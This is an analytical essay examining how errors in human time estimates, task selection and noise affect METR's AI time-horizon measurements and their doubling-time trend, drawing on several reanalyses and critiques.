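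The most important lesson is the sorting effect, in which extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Barry therefore expects that most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have overestimated human times. The size of the exaggeration depends on how widely the true times vary. If they centre on one hour with a standard deviation of a factor of six, and METR's estimates have the error that Barry found, tasks estimated at 24 hours would typically take about 11 hours, and tasks estimated at 8 hours would take a little under 5. The exaggeration would be smaller if researchers already adjust their estimates towards a typical length.

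The way METR looks for new tasks could add to this, because it needed more long tasks as AI systems improved. A benchmark developer who picks tasks for their long estimates will end up with too many overestimates, just as a client who picks the lowest bid tends to get one that is too low. The 73 tasks METR added to TH1.1 were existing HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, so it did not choose them for length alone. The risk is greater for a suite like TH2, which METR built to measure longer horizons.

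Other errors could make the longest human times too low. People tend to overlook routine steps, and in experiments they underestimate larger tasks more than smaller ones, though those experiments covered only small jobs. So the sorting effect is some reason, but not a conclusive one, to think the longest human times are too high.

If errors are as large as Barry found, timing baseliners until they had completed ten of the 26 long tasks with estimated times once each would show the average bias in those estimates to within a factor of about 1.5. If those tasks take 15 hours on average and half of the attempts fail, this would take around 300 hours of work, or about an eighth of what METR used for TH1. METR would also have to pay people for more than eight hours.

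## Whether human time predicts what AI systems find hard

Even if METR had timed a hundred suitable people on every task, the human times would be a useful yardstick only if AI systems did worse on tasks that take people longer. AI systems clearly do worse on the longer tasks in METR's suites, but the strength of this link depends on which tasks the calculation includes. For some kinds of work outside those suites, there is almost no link.

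### The correlation and the range of task lengths

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the AI systems they tested and compared it with the logarithm of the task's human time. Average success fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks (R² = 0.83).

Readers who recalculated R² from METR's public data got much lower figures within each of the three collections that make up TH1:

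| Tasks | Human time | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All of TH1 | 1 second to 30 hours | 0.83 |
| HCAST only | 1 minute to 30 hours | 0.48 |
| SWAA only | 1 to 30 seconds | 0.27 |
| RE-Bench only | about 8 hours | 0.01 |

The relation may still hold inside each collection, but it is harder to detect when human times vary little. Age predicts height very well among children from birth to 18, but poorly within one school year, where the pupils' ages differ too little to outweigh everything else that affects height. RE-Bench is the extreme case. If every task takes eight hours, human time can't explain why AI systems do better on some than on others.

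A rough calculation shows that a single unchanging relation between task length and success could produce most of the pattern in the table. Suppose success always falls by 7 points each time task length doubles, and other influences scatter the tasks around this line with a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is then 0.84 if task lengths have a standard deviation of a factor of 32, 0.47 for a factor of 4, 0.18 for a factor of 2, and zero if all tasks are the same length. These figures are close to the reported ones, but the spreads used are only guesses at those of METR's collections.

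The slope is a better test than R², because a narrow range of task lengths doesn't flatten it. When readers left out the SWAA tasks, average success fell by 7.6 points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 for the full suite. Among tasks longer than a minute, AI success therefore falls about as steeply with human time as it does across the full suite.

Still, 0.83 is too favourable a figure for comparing recent AI systems. The SWAA and HCAST tasks differ in kind as well as length, since SWAA tasks are single questions and HCAST tasks require working at a computer with tools. Every system from GPT-4 onwards that METR tested on SWAA completed at least 97% of it, so those tasks barely distinguish recent systems. The figure for HCAST is more relevant, and there human time leaves about half the variation between tasks unexplained. The HCAST figure drops to 0.41 without the 21 tasks whose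 human times are estimates.

Part of the unexplained half must be noise in the human times. Kwa and colleagues also measured how much better or worse each system did on a task than the task's length predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between systems, so a task that was unexpectedly hard for one tended to be unexpectedly hard for others. They take this as a sign that other properties of the tasks affect all the systems' performance. But errors in the human times would also produce such a correlation, since a task with an inflated human time would look surprisingly easy for every system.

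### Messy tasks of equal length

Kwa and colleagues looked for such properties directly. They listed 16 features that make real work "messier" than a typical benchmark task, such as a changing environment, a resource that can run out, an opponent who exploits mistakes, or no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on each feature.

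Among tasks that take humans the same time, each additional messiness feature lowered AI systems' average success rate by about 8 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the human time. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not. The effect is probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked features they expected to be hard for the AI systems of the time.

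Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so human time may predict what AI systems find hard partly because it tracks messiness. If so, AI systems could do better on very long but tidy benchmark tasks than the tasks' length would suggest. METR's tasks are already tidy. They have 3.2 of the 16 messiness features on average and none has more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. A 20-hour METR task is therefore probably easier for an AI system than 20 hours of ordinary research.

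Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no AI system in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. But the messier half contains more of the long tasks, so length explains some of the failures. Kwa and colleagues found that success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half between January 2023 and May 2025. Within the narrow range of messiness they could test, messiness lowered AI performance but did not slow its growth.

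A change that makes a task slower for humans can make it easier for an AI system, as one small METR experiment shows. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. It took human baseliners 24 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 succeeded 34% of the time. METR then gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the question less specific about where to look. The new version took baseliners 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report title in the question, which differed slightly from the title in the file, and guessed when it found nothing. Without a title to search for, it looked more broadly. This is a single task, but METR's formula would have predicted a clear drop in success.

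### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR assumes in its formula that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the AI systems' results.

If only the best pupils in an exam got a question right, it is a hard one. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every pupil together, choosing the values that best explain the whole table of results. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, the chance p that an AI system completes a task satisfies

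log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a constant shared by all systems. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success.

They then fitted a smooth curve that converts human time into expected difficulty. The curve can bend, but expected difficulty never falls as human time increases. The model allows individual tasks to be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and closely related tasks to deviate together. It also accounts for repeated runs not being independent. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tests.

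Nguyen and Fithian tested the new model by repeatedly fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results for the rest. It was more accurate than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though for most AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two versions made nearly the same predictions for the strongest systems, so the correction matters more for the AI systems of 2023 and 2024 than for today's.

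The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so equal ratios of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In that stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. An AI system with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length than one with a 4-minute horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve flattens. One possible cause is the time METR's baseliners spent reading instructions, which was a large part of their total time on short tasks. If some tasks have much longer instructions than others, human times in this range partly reflect reading time, which hardly matters to an AI system. An overhead that was the same for every task would instead steepen the curve, by squeezing tasks of different difficulty into a narrow range of human times. Another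 possible cause is that early AI systems failed mainly because they were bad at operating a computer, which a 2-minute HCAST task requires as much as a 30-minute one.

The curve also ends at 30 hours, where METR's data ended. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay nearly straight for tasks that take weeks or months. If it flattened again, time horizons would rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it steepened, they would rise slowly even while AI systems kept improving.

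### An ability score that matches METR's chart

The model gives each AI system an ability score, α, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's published time horizons as closely as possible on a logarithmic scale. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than the match with the time horizons from their own model, which take the flat stretch into account.

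They suggest that METR's method may in effect measure ability in this sense and report it in minutes. The method estimates a system's ability from its results across the whole suite, where a straight line is a good enough approximation. The flat stretch distorts the conversion into minutes but has little effect on the ability estimates.

This supports METR's ranking of AI systems and the relative sizes of the gaps between them on its logarithmic chart, since a method that estimates difficulty from AI results reproduces both. The match is much weaker evidence about the doubling time. To calculate it, Nguyen and Fithian had to choose a starting point and the number of doublings per unit of ability, and they chose both to fit METR's horizons. The number of doublings per unit determines the doubling time, and it has to come from human times because ability scores alone can't supply it.

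### Does AI capability have equal steps?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure supports the conclusion that AI has become twice as capable when its time horizon doubles. Saying how much better one AI system is than another requires a scale with equal intervals, like the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Exam marks lack this property. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but isn't 50% better.

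Lewis argues that time horizons don't escape the problem, even though minutes have equal intervals and a true zero. Minutes measure tasks, and Lewis says that treating them as units of capability has absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes exceeds Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so this one upgrade would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this example may be unfair. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade amounts to only about 40% of all earlier progress, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is very uncertain. But the same result follows for any quantity that grows exponentially, because the gain over any period longer than one doubling exceeds everything that came before.

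Lewis also finds that the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the plain percentage of METR's tasks that a system completes. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. The same results can therefore appear as steady growth in a test score or as exponential growth in a time horizon, and we can't determine from these data which is the true shape of progress.

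Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from people. Perhaps the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to that person's ability:

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A child learning multiplication tables may take hundreds of times as long as a doctoral student in mathematics to solve a problem, but we wouldn't normally call the student hundreds of times better at maths. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability. A less able group of baseliners would also take longer by the same factor on every task, which would leave the doubling time unchanged.

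The lognormal spread of programmers' times fits this idea. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers fits it less well, because familiarity with the code seemed to save a roughly fixed amount of time rather than a fixed proportion.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve supports Lewis's main claim, because it shows that even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Their ability score comes closer to having equal steps, since in their model one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Lewis would answer that these are equal steps in the odds of passing METR's tests, and that nobody knows how those odds relate to general capability, or even to skill at real software work.

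The steps may not be equal across METR's suite either. If HCAST tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than SWAA tasks do, steady progress would seem to speed up once AI systems had mastered SWAA and began to advance through HCAST. Lewis thinks this could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. Oddly, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% earlier. This fits Lewis's explanation, since it shows that one curve doesn't fit both SWAA and HCAST well, but a real acceleration in 2024 would look much the same on METR's chart.

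The best reply to Lewis is that a time horizon can be informative without measuring capability. If the best AI systems could complete half of all four-hour tasks last year and can complete half of all 16-hour tasks this year, AI can now do longer tasks, whether or not the two doublings were equal gains in capability. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage month-long projects can extrapolate the trend in hours without defining capability. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation but notes that the forecaster must still show that a one-month horizon would matter as much as people assume.

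This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though it gives up a good deal.

Human time estimates can't show that AI has become twice as capable, or settle whether its capability is accelerating. They are also useful only where human time predicts AI success. Otherwise, "AI can do four-hour tasks" gives very little information about what AI can do.

### Work where human time predicts little

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats a time horizon as meaningless if, for more than half of the AI systems tested, the odds of failure rise by less than a factor of 1.28 with each doubling of task length. On METR's own tasks, the factor is typically about 1.8.

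METR found that substitutes for human time can be very poor predictors of AI success. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid, which might be expected to reflect hours of work. On these jobs, o1's success had no significant correlation with price range. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as HCAST. The result is weak evidence against human time itself, since price also depends on urgency, bargaining and how many freelancers want the job, and METR's comparison used no timings of people doing the work.

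The length of a video is a similarly poor guide to how hard questions about it are to answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can skip through a long video, so its length also doesn't measure how long a person would take to answer. METR tested GPT-4o-mini on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter for the question, and found little or no relation between the length of those parts and the model's success. METR suspects that longer videos don't add reasoning steps the way longer programming tasks do.

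The most serious challenge comes from a study that asked workers how long tasks take. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, keeping those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of each task, and 41 AI models from 2023 to 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long each example would take and rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

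The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and success barely depended on task length. Tasks ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. This tenfold increase cut the odds of success by 24%, compared with 66% when Mertens and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on METR's data. Each doubling of length changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.08, far below METR's minimum of 1.28. The relation between length and success was not statistically significant in about half of the 22 occupational groups, including law and health care.

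In Mertens and colleagues' data, human time explained only about 0.5% of the variation in whether an answer succeeded. This isn't comparable with METR's 83%, because they were predicting single yes-or-no ratings, which are inevitably noisy, while METR used averages over many runs and systems. When Mertens and colleagues averaged their data within ten bands of task length, R² rose to 0.91. The two studies' slopes are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by a factor of four.

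Random errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and concluded that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. They consider an error that large implausible. But the simulation added errors to the stated times, which already contain whatever errors the workers made. The published percentiles imply that the stated times have a standard deviation of a factor of about 4.6. Error would explain the whole difference if it made up three quarters of that variance, which requires a typical error of only a factor of about 2.4.

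Even then, the true lengths would vary by a factor of only about two, which is hard to believe for work that ranges from minutes to weeks. If the workers' estimates were as noisy as those of METR's researchers, the corrected slope would be about half of METR's. Error in the estimates could therefore explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The subject matter doesn't explain the rest, because the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was about the same as the average. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are open-ended. The format may matter too. Each example was about 150 words long and the answer could have at most 700, so a worker who stated 20 hours may have had in mind a much larger job than the one the AI model did. A benchmark in this format also can't include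 the long chains of dependent steps, each of which might fail, that METR's longer tasks require.

A weak relation also makes doubling times misleading. If the slope stays the same over time, then

doublings per year = (yearly gain in log odds) ÷ (log odds lost per doubling of human time)

For the best models in their study, Mertens and colleagues found a yearly gain of 0.41 and a loss of 0.093 per doubling of task length. Dividing the gain by the loss gives 4.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's latest figure. With the steeper slope they calculated from METR's data, a loss of 0.325 per doubling, the same yearly gain would mean one doubling every 9.5 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success changes at a fixed task length. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second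 quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

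## How errors in human time change the measured trend

On METR's software tasks, human time predicts AI success well enough for a doubling time to be meaningful. The pattern of errors in the human times affects that doubling time more than the size of the errors does. Overestimating every task's time tenfold would not change the doubling time, but overestimating only the longest tasks' times twofold would make progress since early 2025 look about a quarter faster than it was.

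### The same error in every task

METR's formula predicts a system's success from the difference between log h and log t, where h is the system's time horizon and t is the human time of the task. Suppose METR records every task at c times its true length. Each log t is then too high by log c, and the fitted horizon rises to match:

log h′ = log h + log c

where h′ is the horizon METR reports. Every point on METR's logarithmic chart moves up by the same distance, so the trend line moves up without tilting. If c is 2, a system with a true horizon of 2 hours appears to have one of 4 hours, and a successor with a true horizon of 4 hours appears to have one of 8. Both horizons are wrong, but the doubling is real.

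Some of METR's choices shift every horizon by roughly the same factor. For example, if it averaged baseliners' times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, every horizon would rise by about a quarter. Luck in task selection has a similar effect. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happened to contain tasks that are easy for AI would raise all the systems' horizons together. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one system.

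### Errors that grow with task length

The doubling time does change if the error grows with the length of the task. A convenient way to write such an error is

recorded time = c × (true time)^γ

If γ is 1, every task is wrong by the same factor c. If γ is 1.1 and c is 1, with times in hours, a 1-hour task gets the right human time, a 10-hour task gets 12.6 hours, and a 100-hour task gets 158. Horizons are in the same units as task lengths, so they change in the same way:

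log h′ = log c + γ log h

Each true doubling of the horizon therefore shows up as γ doublings, which means that

measured doubling time = true doubling time ÷ γ

With γ at 1.1, a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 3.6 months. If γ is below 1, progress looks slower than it is.

Nobody has measured γ for METR's suites, and it could be above or below 1. METR's practice of counting only successful attempts lowers it, because failures are most common on long tasks. In the earlier example of a strict eight-hour limit, tasks that really take 4 and 16 hours were recorded at 3.1 and 5.2 hours. Between those lengths γ is only about 0.37, so a true doubling time of 4 months would be measured as about 11 months. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that they may be underestimating the pace of progress. But that range covers only two doublings of task length, and most tasks of eight hours or more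 have estimated times, which the limit can't shorten directly.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, seems to have an error in the other direction. Its annotators underestimated how long METR's baseliners would need for the easiest repairs. Kwa and colleagues think this lowers the weaker systems' horizons and so makes the doubling time on that benchmark too short.

A fixed overhead makes γ change with task length. If every human time includes 15 minutes for reading instructions and setting up, doubling the real work from 5 to 10 minutes raises the recorded time only from 20 to 25 minutes, while doubling it from 8 to 16 hours nearly doubles the recorded time. Steady progress would therefore look slow while AI systems were mastering short tasks and would seem to accelerate once they reached long ones. The effect probably isn't large in METR's data, since a uniform overhead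 would produce the opposite of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

### An error in the longest tasks only

The human times for the longest tasks are the most open to doubt, since most of them are estimates. A worked example shows how much these times matter. METR's announcement of TH1.1 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes, and Kinniment and colleagues put the best public systems of November 2026 at up to 27 hours. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months.

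If the longest human times are twice what they should be, but those around an hour are right, the true horizon is 13.5 hours. The horizon then doubled 3.75 times in 20 months instead of 4.75 times, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months.

The same error matters much less over the whole period since GPT-2. The measured trend rises from 2 seconds in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 15.6 doublings in 93 months, or one every 6.0 months. Removing one doubling lengthens this only to 6.4 months. The table applies the same calculation to errors of other sizes.

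| Error in the longest human times | Doubling time since early 2025 | Doubling time since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true length | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
| None | 4.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 1.5 times the true length | 4.8 months | 6.2 months |
| Twice the true length | 5.3 months | 6.4 months |
| Three times the true length | 6.3 months | 6.7 months |

These figures are rough because the dates are rounded, the horizons come from different task suites, and joining two endpoints is cruder than METR's regression, which uses all the leading systems in between.

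The same method shows how large an error would make the recent acceleration disappear. The horizon took 73 months to rise from 2 seconds to 1 hour, doubling about every 6.8 months. At that pace, it would have reached about 7.8 hours by November 2026 instead of 27 hours. To account for the difference, the human time estimates for the longest tasks would have to be about 3.5 times too high on average, whereas METR's researchers sometimes misjudge a single task by that much.

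### How far the range of task lengths protects the trend

In a later piece for METR, Kwa defends the original result by arguing that task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000, so even errors correlated with length wouldn't affect the doubling time much. The formula for γ supports this. If human times are correct at the short end of a 10,000-fold range and gradually rise to twice their true values at the long end, γ is about 1.08, and the true doubling time is 8% longer than the measured one.

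Kwa makes a similar argument about the start of the trend, where METR needs the very short SWAA tasks to measure the earliest systems and some readers worry about the quality of those tasks. Kwa says it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. With the endpoints used above, those values give doubling times of 5.3 and 6.2 months.

Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that this defence has a weakness, because most of the longer tasks have no measured times. If METR systematically over- or underestimates how long those tasks take people, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

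Kwa's defence and Cunningham's caveat can both hold, because the caveat concerns only the most recent part of the trend since 2019 that Kwa defends. A researcher who fits a line only to recent systems loses most of the range that made the errors harmless. If human time estimates are correct at a true horizon of 1 hour but twice too long at 13.5 hours, γ is 1.27, not 1.08. The doubling times that people now quote most, including METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, describe recent systems, so they are much more sensitive to these errors than the original seven-month figure.

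### Why random errors don't cancel out

Even when errors are random and the suite is large, the longest recorded times tend to be too long because of the sorting effect. An AI system that completes half of the tasks marked "16 hours" is therefore completing half of a group that typically takes people less than 16 hours.

The size of the distortion depends on how much of the variation in recorded times is real. Let σx² be the variance of the logarithms of the true times, and σu² the variance of the errors in those logarithms. The reliability of the recorded times is

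λ = σx² / (σx² + σu²)

Perfect human times have a λ of 1, and pure noise has a λ of 0. If the true times and the errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, then tasks whose recorded time has logarithm w have an average true logarithm of m + λ(w − m), where m is the average for the whole suite. A system succeeds on half of these tasks when that average equals log h. Solving for w gives the horizon that METR would report:

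log h′ − m = (log h − m) / λ

Random error therefore pushes measured horizons away from the average task length. Suppose the average is 1 hour and λ is 0.75. A true horizon of 8 hours then appears as 16 hours, a horizon of 1 hour is unaffected, and a horizon of 7.5 minutes appears as 3.75 minutes. Random error also makes progress look faster, because going from 1 hour to 8 hours is three doublings but looks like four. In this simple model, the measured doubling time is λ times the true one.

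The reliability, λ, is high when true task lengths vary a lot. If the lengths in TH1.1, which run from seconds to 30 hours, have a standard deviation of a factor of 32, λ would be 0.92 even if every human time were as noisy as METR researchers' estimates.

But SWAA tasks of a few seconds are little help in judging whether a 12-hour horizon is right, and errors make up a larger share of the variation among the longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times in TH1.1 are experts' estimates, or about two fifths of those for tasks outside SWAA. For these longer tasks, λ is roughly 0.85 if we assume that the estimates are as noisy as METR's own checks suggest, that each remaining time is an average of three or four successful attempts, and that true lengths centre on 1 hour with a standard deviation of a factor of six. A reported horizon of 12 hours would then correspond to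 a true one of a little over 8.

The distortion also depends on the average length of the tasks. In the example with a λ of 0.75, METR would report a horizon of 8 hours as 16 because it is far above the average task length, but would report it correctly if the average task took 8 hours. The longer tasks in TH2 should therefore reduce this overstatement for today's best systems, even if more of the human times are estimates. Because the task lengths differ, random error also distorts horizons from TH1 and TH2 differently, which is another reason to be careful about joining the two in one trend.

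### Estimating the effect of noise by adding more

Barry's analysis for METR estimated the effect of random error on the real data with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Because the noise already in METR's human times can't be removed, the method adds more and measures how the horizons change.

Barry multiplied each human time by a random factor that varied as much as the errors already found in estimated and measured times, but left the SWAA times unchanged because they hardly affect the results of interest. For each amount of added noise, Barry created 200 altered data sets and calculated horizons from each. A curve fitted to these results shows how a system's horizon rises as noise increases. Extending the curve back by the amount of noise already in the data gives an estimate of the horizon without noise.

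The correction lowers the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system at the time, by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The corrected figure is still within METR's 95% confidence interval.

The correction is very uncertain. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there can be no data. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150% in 95% of the simulations. Barry can't rule out a true reduction of between 0% and 60%, which would put the horizon between about 5 and 12 hours.

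The correction brings different methods into closer agreement, which is some evidence that it improves the estimates. Barry also tried giving every AI system the same slope β instead of its own, and this predicted results on unseen tasks better than the other curves did. Before the correction, the common slope gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours, while three other methods gave 11 or 12. Afterwards, all four gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The common-slope horizon fell by only 6%, so switching to a common slope would remove much of the overstatement without any simulation. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope predicts better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

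The 80% horizon instead rises by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Random error flattens the success curve because some tasks marked as taking one hour really take four, and AI systems often fail at those. A strong system therefore looks less dependable on short tasks than it is.

Barry also tried a cruder check, capping every human time at 8 hours. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so wild overestimates of a few very long tasks can't be the main reason for the long horizons. The cap doesn't correct errors below 8 hours, such as a 6-hour estimate for a task that really takes 2, so the check probably misses part of the problem.

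According to Barry, noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5. Correcting for it therefore lowers only the recent end of the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out about a year apart, the measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling every 3.3 months. With the corrected figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.1 months.

This also explains why random error seemed harmless in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which they multiplied every human time by a random factor, drawn from the spread of real baseliners' times, and recalculated when AI would reach a one-month horizon. Kwa later described the impact as minimal. At the time of the paper, the best system had a horizon of under two hours and METR had tasks of up to 30 hours, so the leading systems' horizons were not yet close to the length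 of the longest tasks, where the overstatement is worst.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

Barry's correction deals with single systems, whereas ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, traced how errors in human times affect the doubling time. It allowed for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

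The horizons were much less stable than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry found that single attempts vary by a similar factor, 2.2. A systematic error of this size would occur if the baseliners were all unusually slow, or all unusually fast, on every task. It would shift the whole chart up or down, leaving the doubling time almost unchanged.

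Including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which could change the trend's slope slightly. Even if the weakest systems' horizons rose by 28% and the strongest systems' by 47%, the ratio between them would grow by 15%, or about a fifth of a doubling. Over the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, that would shorten the doubling time by about 4%.

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. That is a small increase for such noisy data, but METR's intervals were already very wide.

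The results are consistent with Barry's. Cutting the best system's horizon by 36% removes about two thirds of a doubling. The horizon has doubled more than 14 times since GPT-2, so this cut changes the long-run doubling time by about 5%.

ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, a bias that can't be tested with the public data. This is plausible, since hard tasks need specialists and baseliners seem to have had some choice about what to attempt. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be half what the second group would have needed. Correcting for this would shorten the doubling time since early 2025 from 4.2 months to 3.5. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. A record of who attempted which task would probably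 be enough, as long as stronger and weaker baseliners attempted some of the same tasks.

### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the recent trend more than any variation in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis did. METR's announcement gives the doubling times before and after.

| Period | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
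| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend became steeper because the estimated time horizons of weaker systems fell and those of stronger ones rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between these two systems, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times under TH1, or once every 4.7 months, and 6.5 times under TH1.1, or once every 3.7 months. The long trend could not have changed much, because its starting points are the same in both columns.

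METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but the new suite produced nearly the same horizons on both systems. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The revised human times for 26 older tasks may also have contributed.

Errors in human time are hard to tell apart from differences in difficulty. A 4-hour task that METR wrongly marks as 16 hours and a real 16-hour task that happens to be easy for AI produce the same results, and both raise the horizons of the strongest systems. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but the AI results alone can't show whether the long tasks added in TH1.1 were easy for their length or shorter than METR thought. Timing people on those tasks could show which explanation is right.

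Most of the acceleration that some readers saw in the new figures comes from comparing different periods, and the rest comes from the new tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 update, concluded that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. But TH1 had already given a doubling time of 109 days for systems since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year.

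A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Barry recalculated the 50% horizons without the tasks in TH1.1 that METR has published, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most systems' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing the five RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of that drop. Opus 4.5 had fallen short on four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run at three of the four and on 86% of runs at the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation work.

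Without the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon probably depends on estimates for every task of eight hours or more. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, ahead of noise in the human times.

### Comparing AI with people's success rates

METR's 50% horizon does not account for how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task at which an AI system succeeds more often than METR's baseliners did. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

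To calculate it, one fits a curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, just as METR does for AI systems, and finds where the two curves cross. If the log odds of success are a − b log₂ t for the AI system and a′ − b′ log₂ t for people, with t in minutes, the crossing is at

log₂ t = (a − a′) / (b − b′)

GPT-5 has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58, while the baseliners have a′ = 2.55 and b′ = 0.39. GPT-5 succeeds more often than the baseliners on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at 269 minutes, about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes in TH1.

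The denominator, b − b′, approaches zero as an AI system's slope approaches that of the baseliners, so a tiny change in either slope moves the crossing enormously. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, and its crossing with the human curve was at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The proposal warns against reading much into that number.

The level also depends heavily on how good the baseliners were. Their fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If better-paid or more persistent people would have succeeded at half of those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes instead of 444 billion minutes. METR thinks its payment scheme made the baseliners' success rates too low. No plausible error in human time could change METR's own horizons nearly as much.

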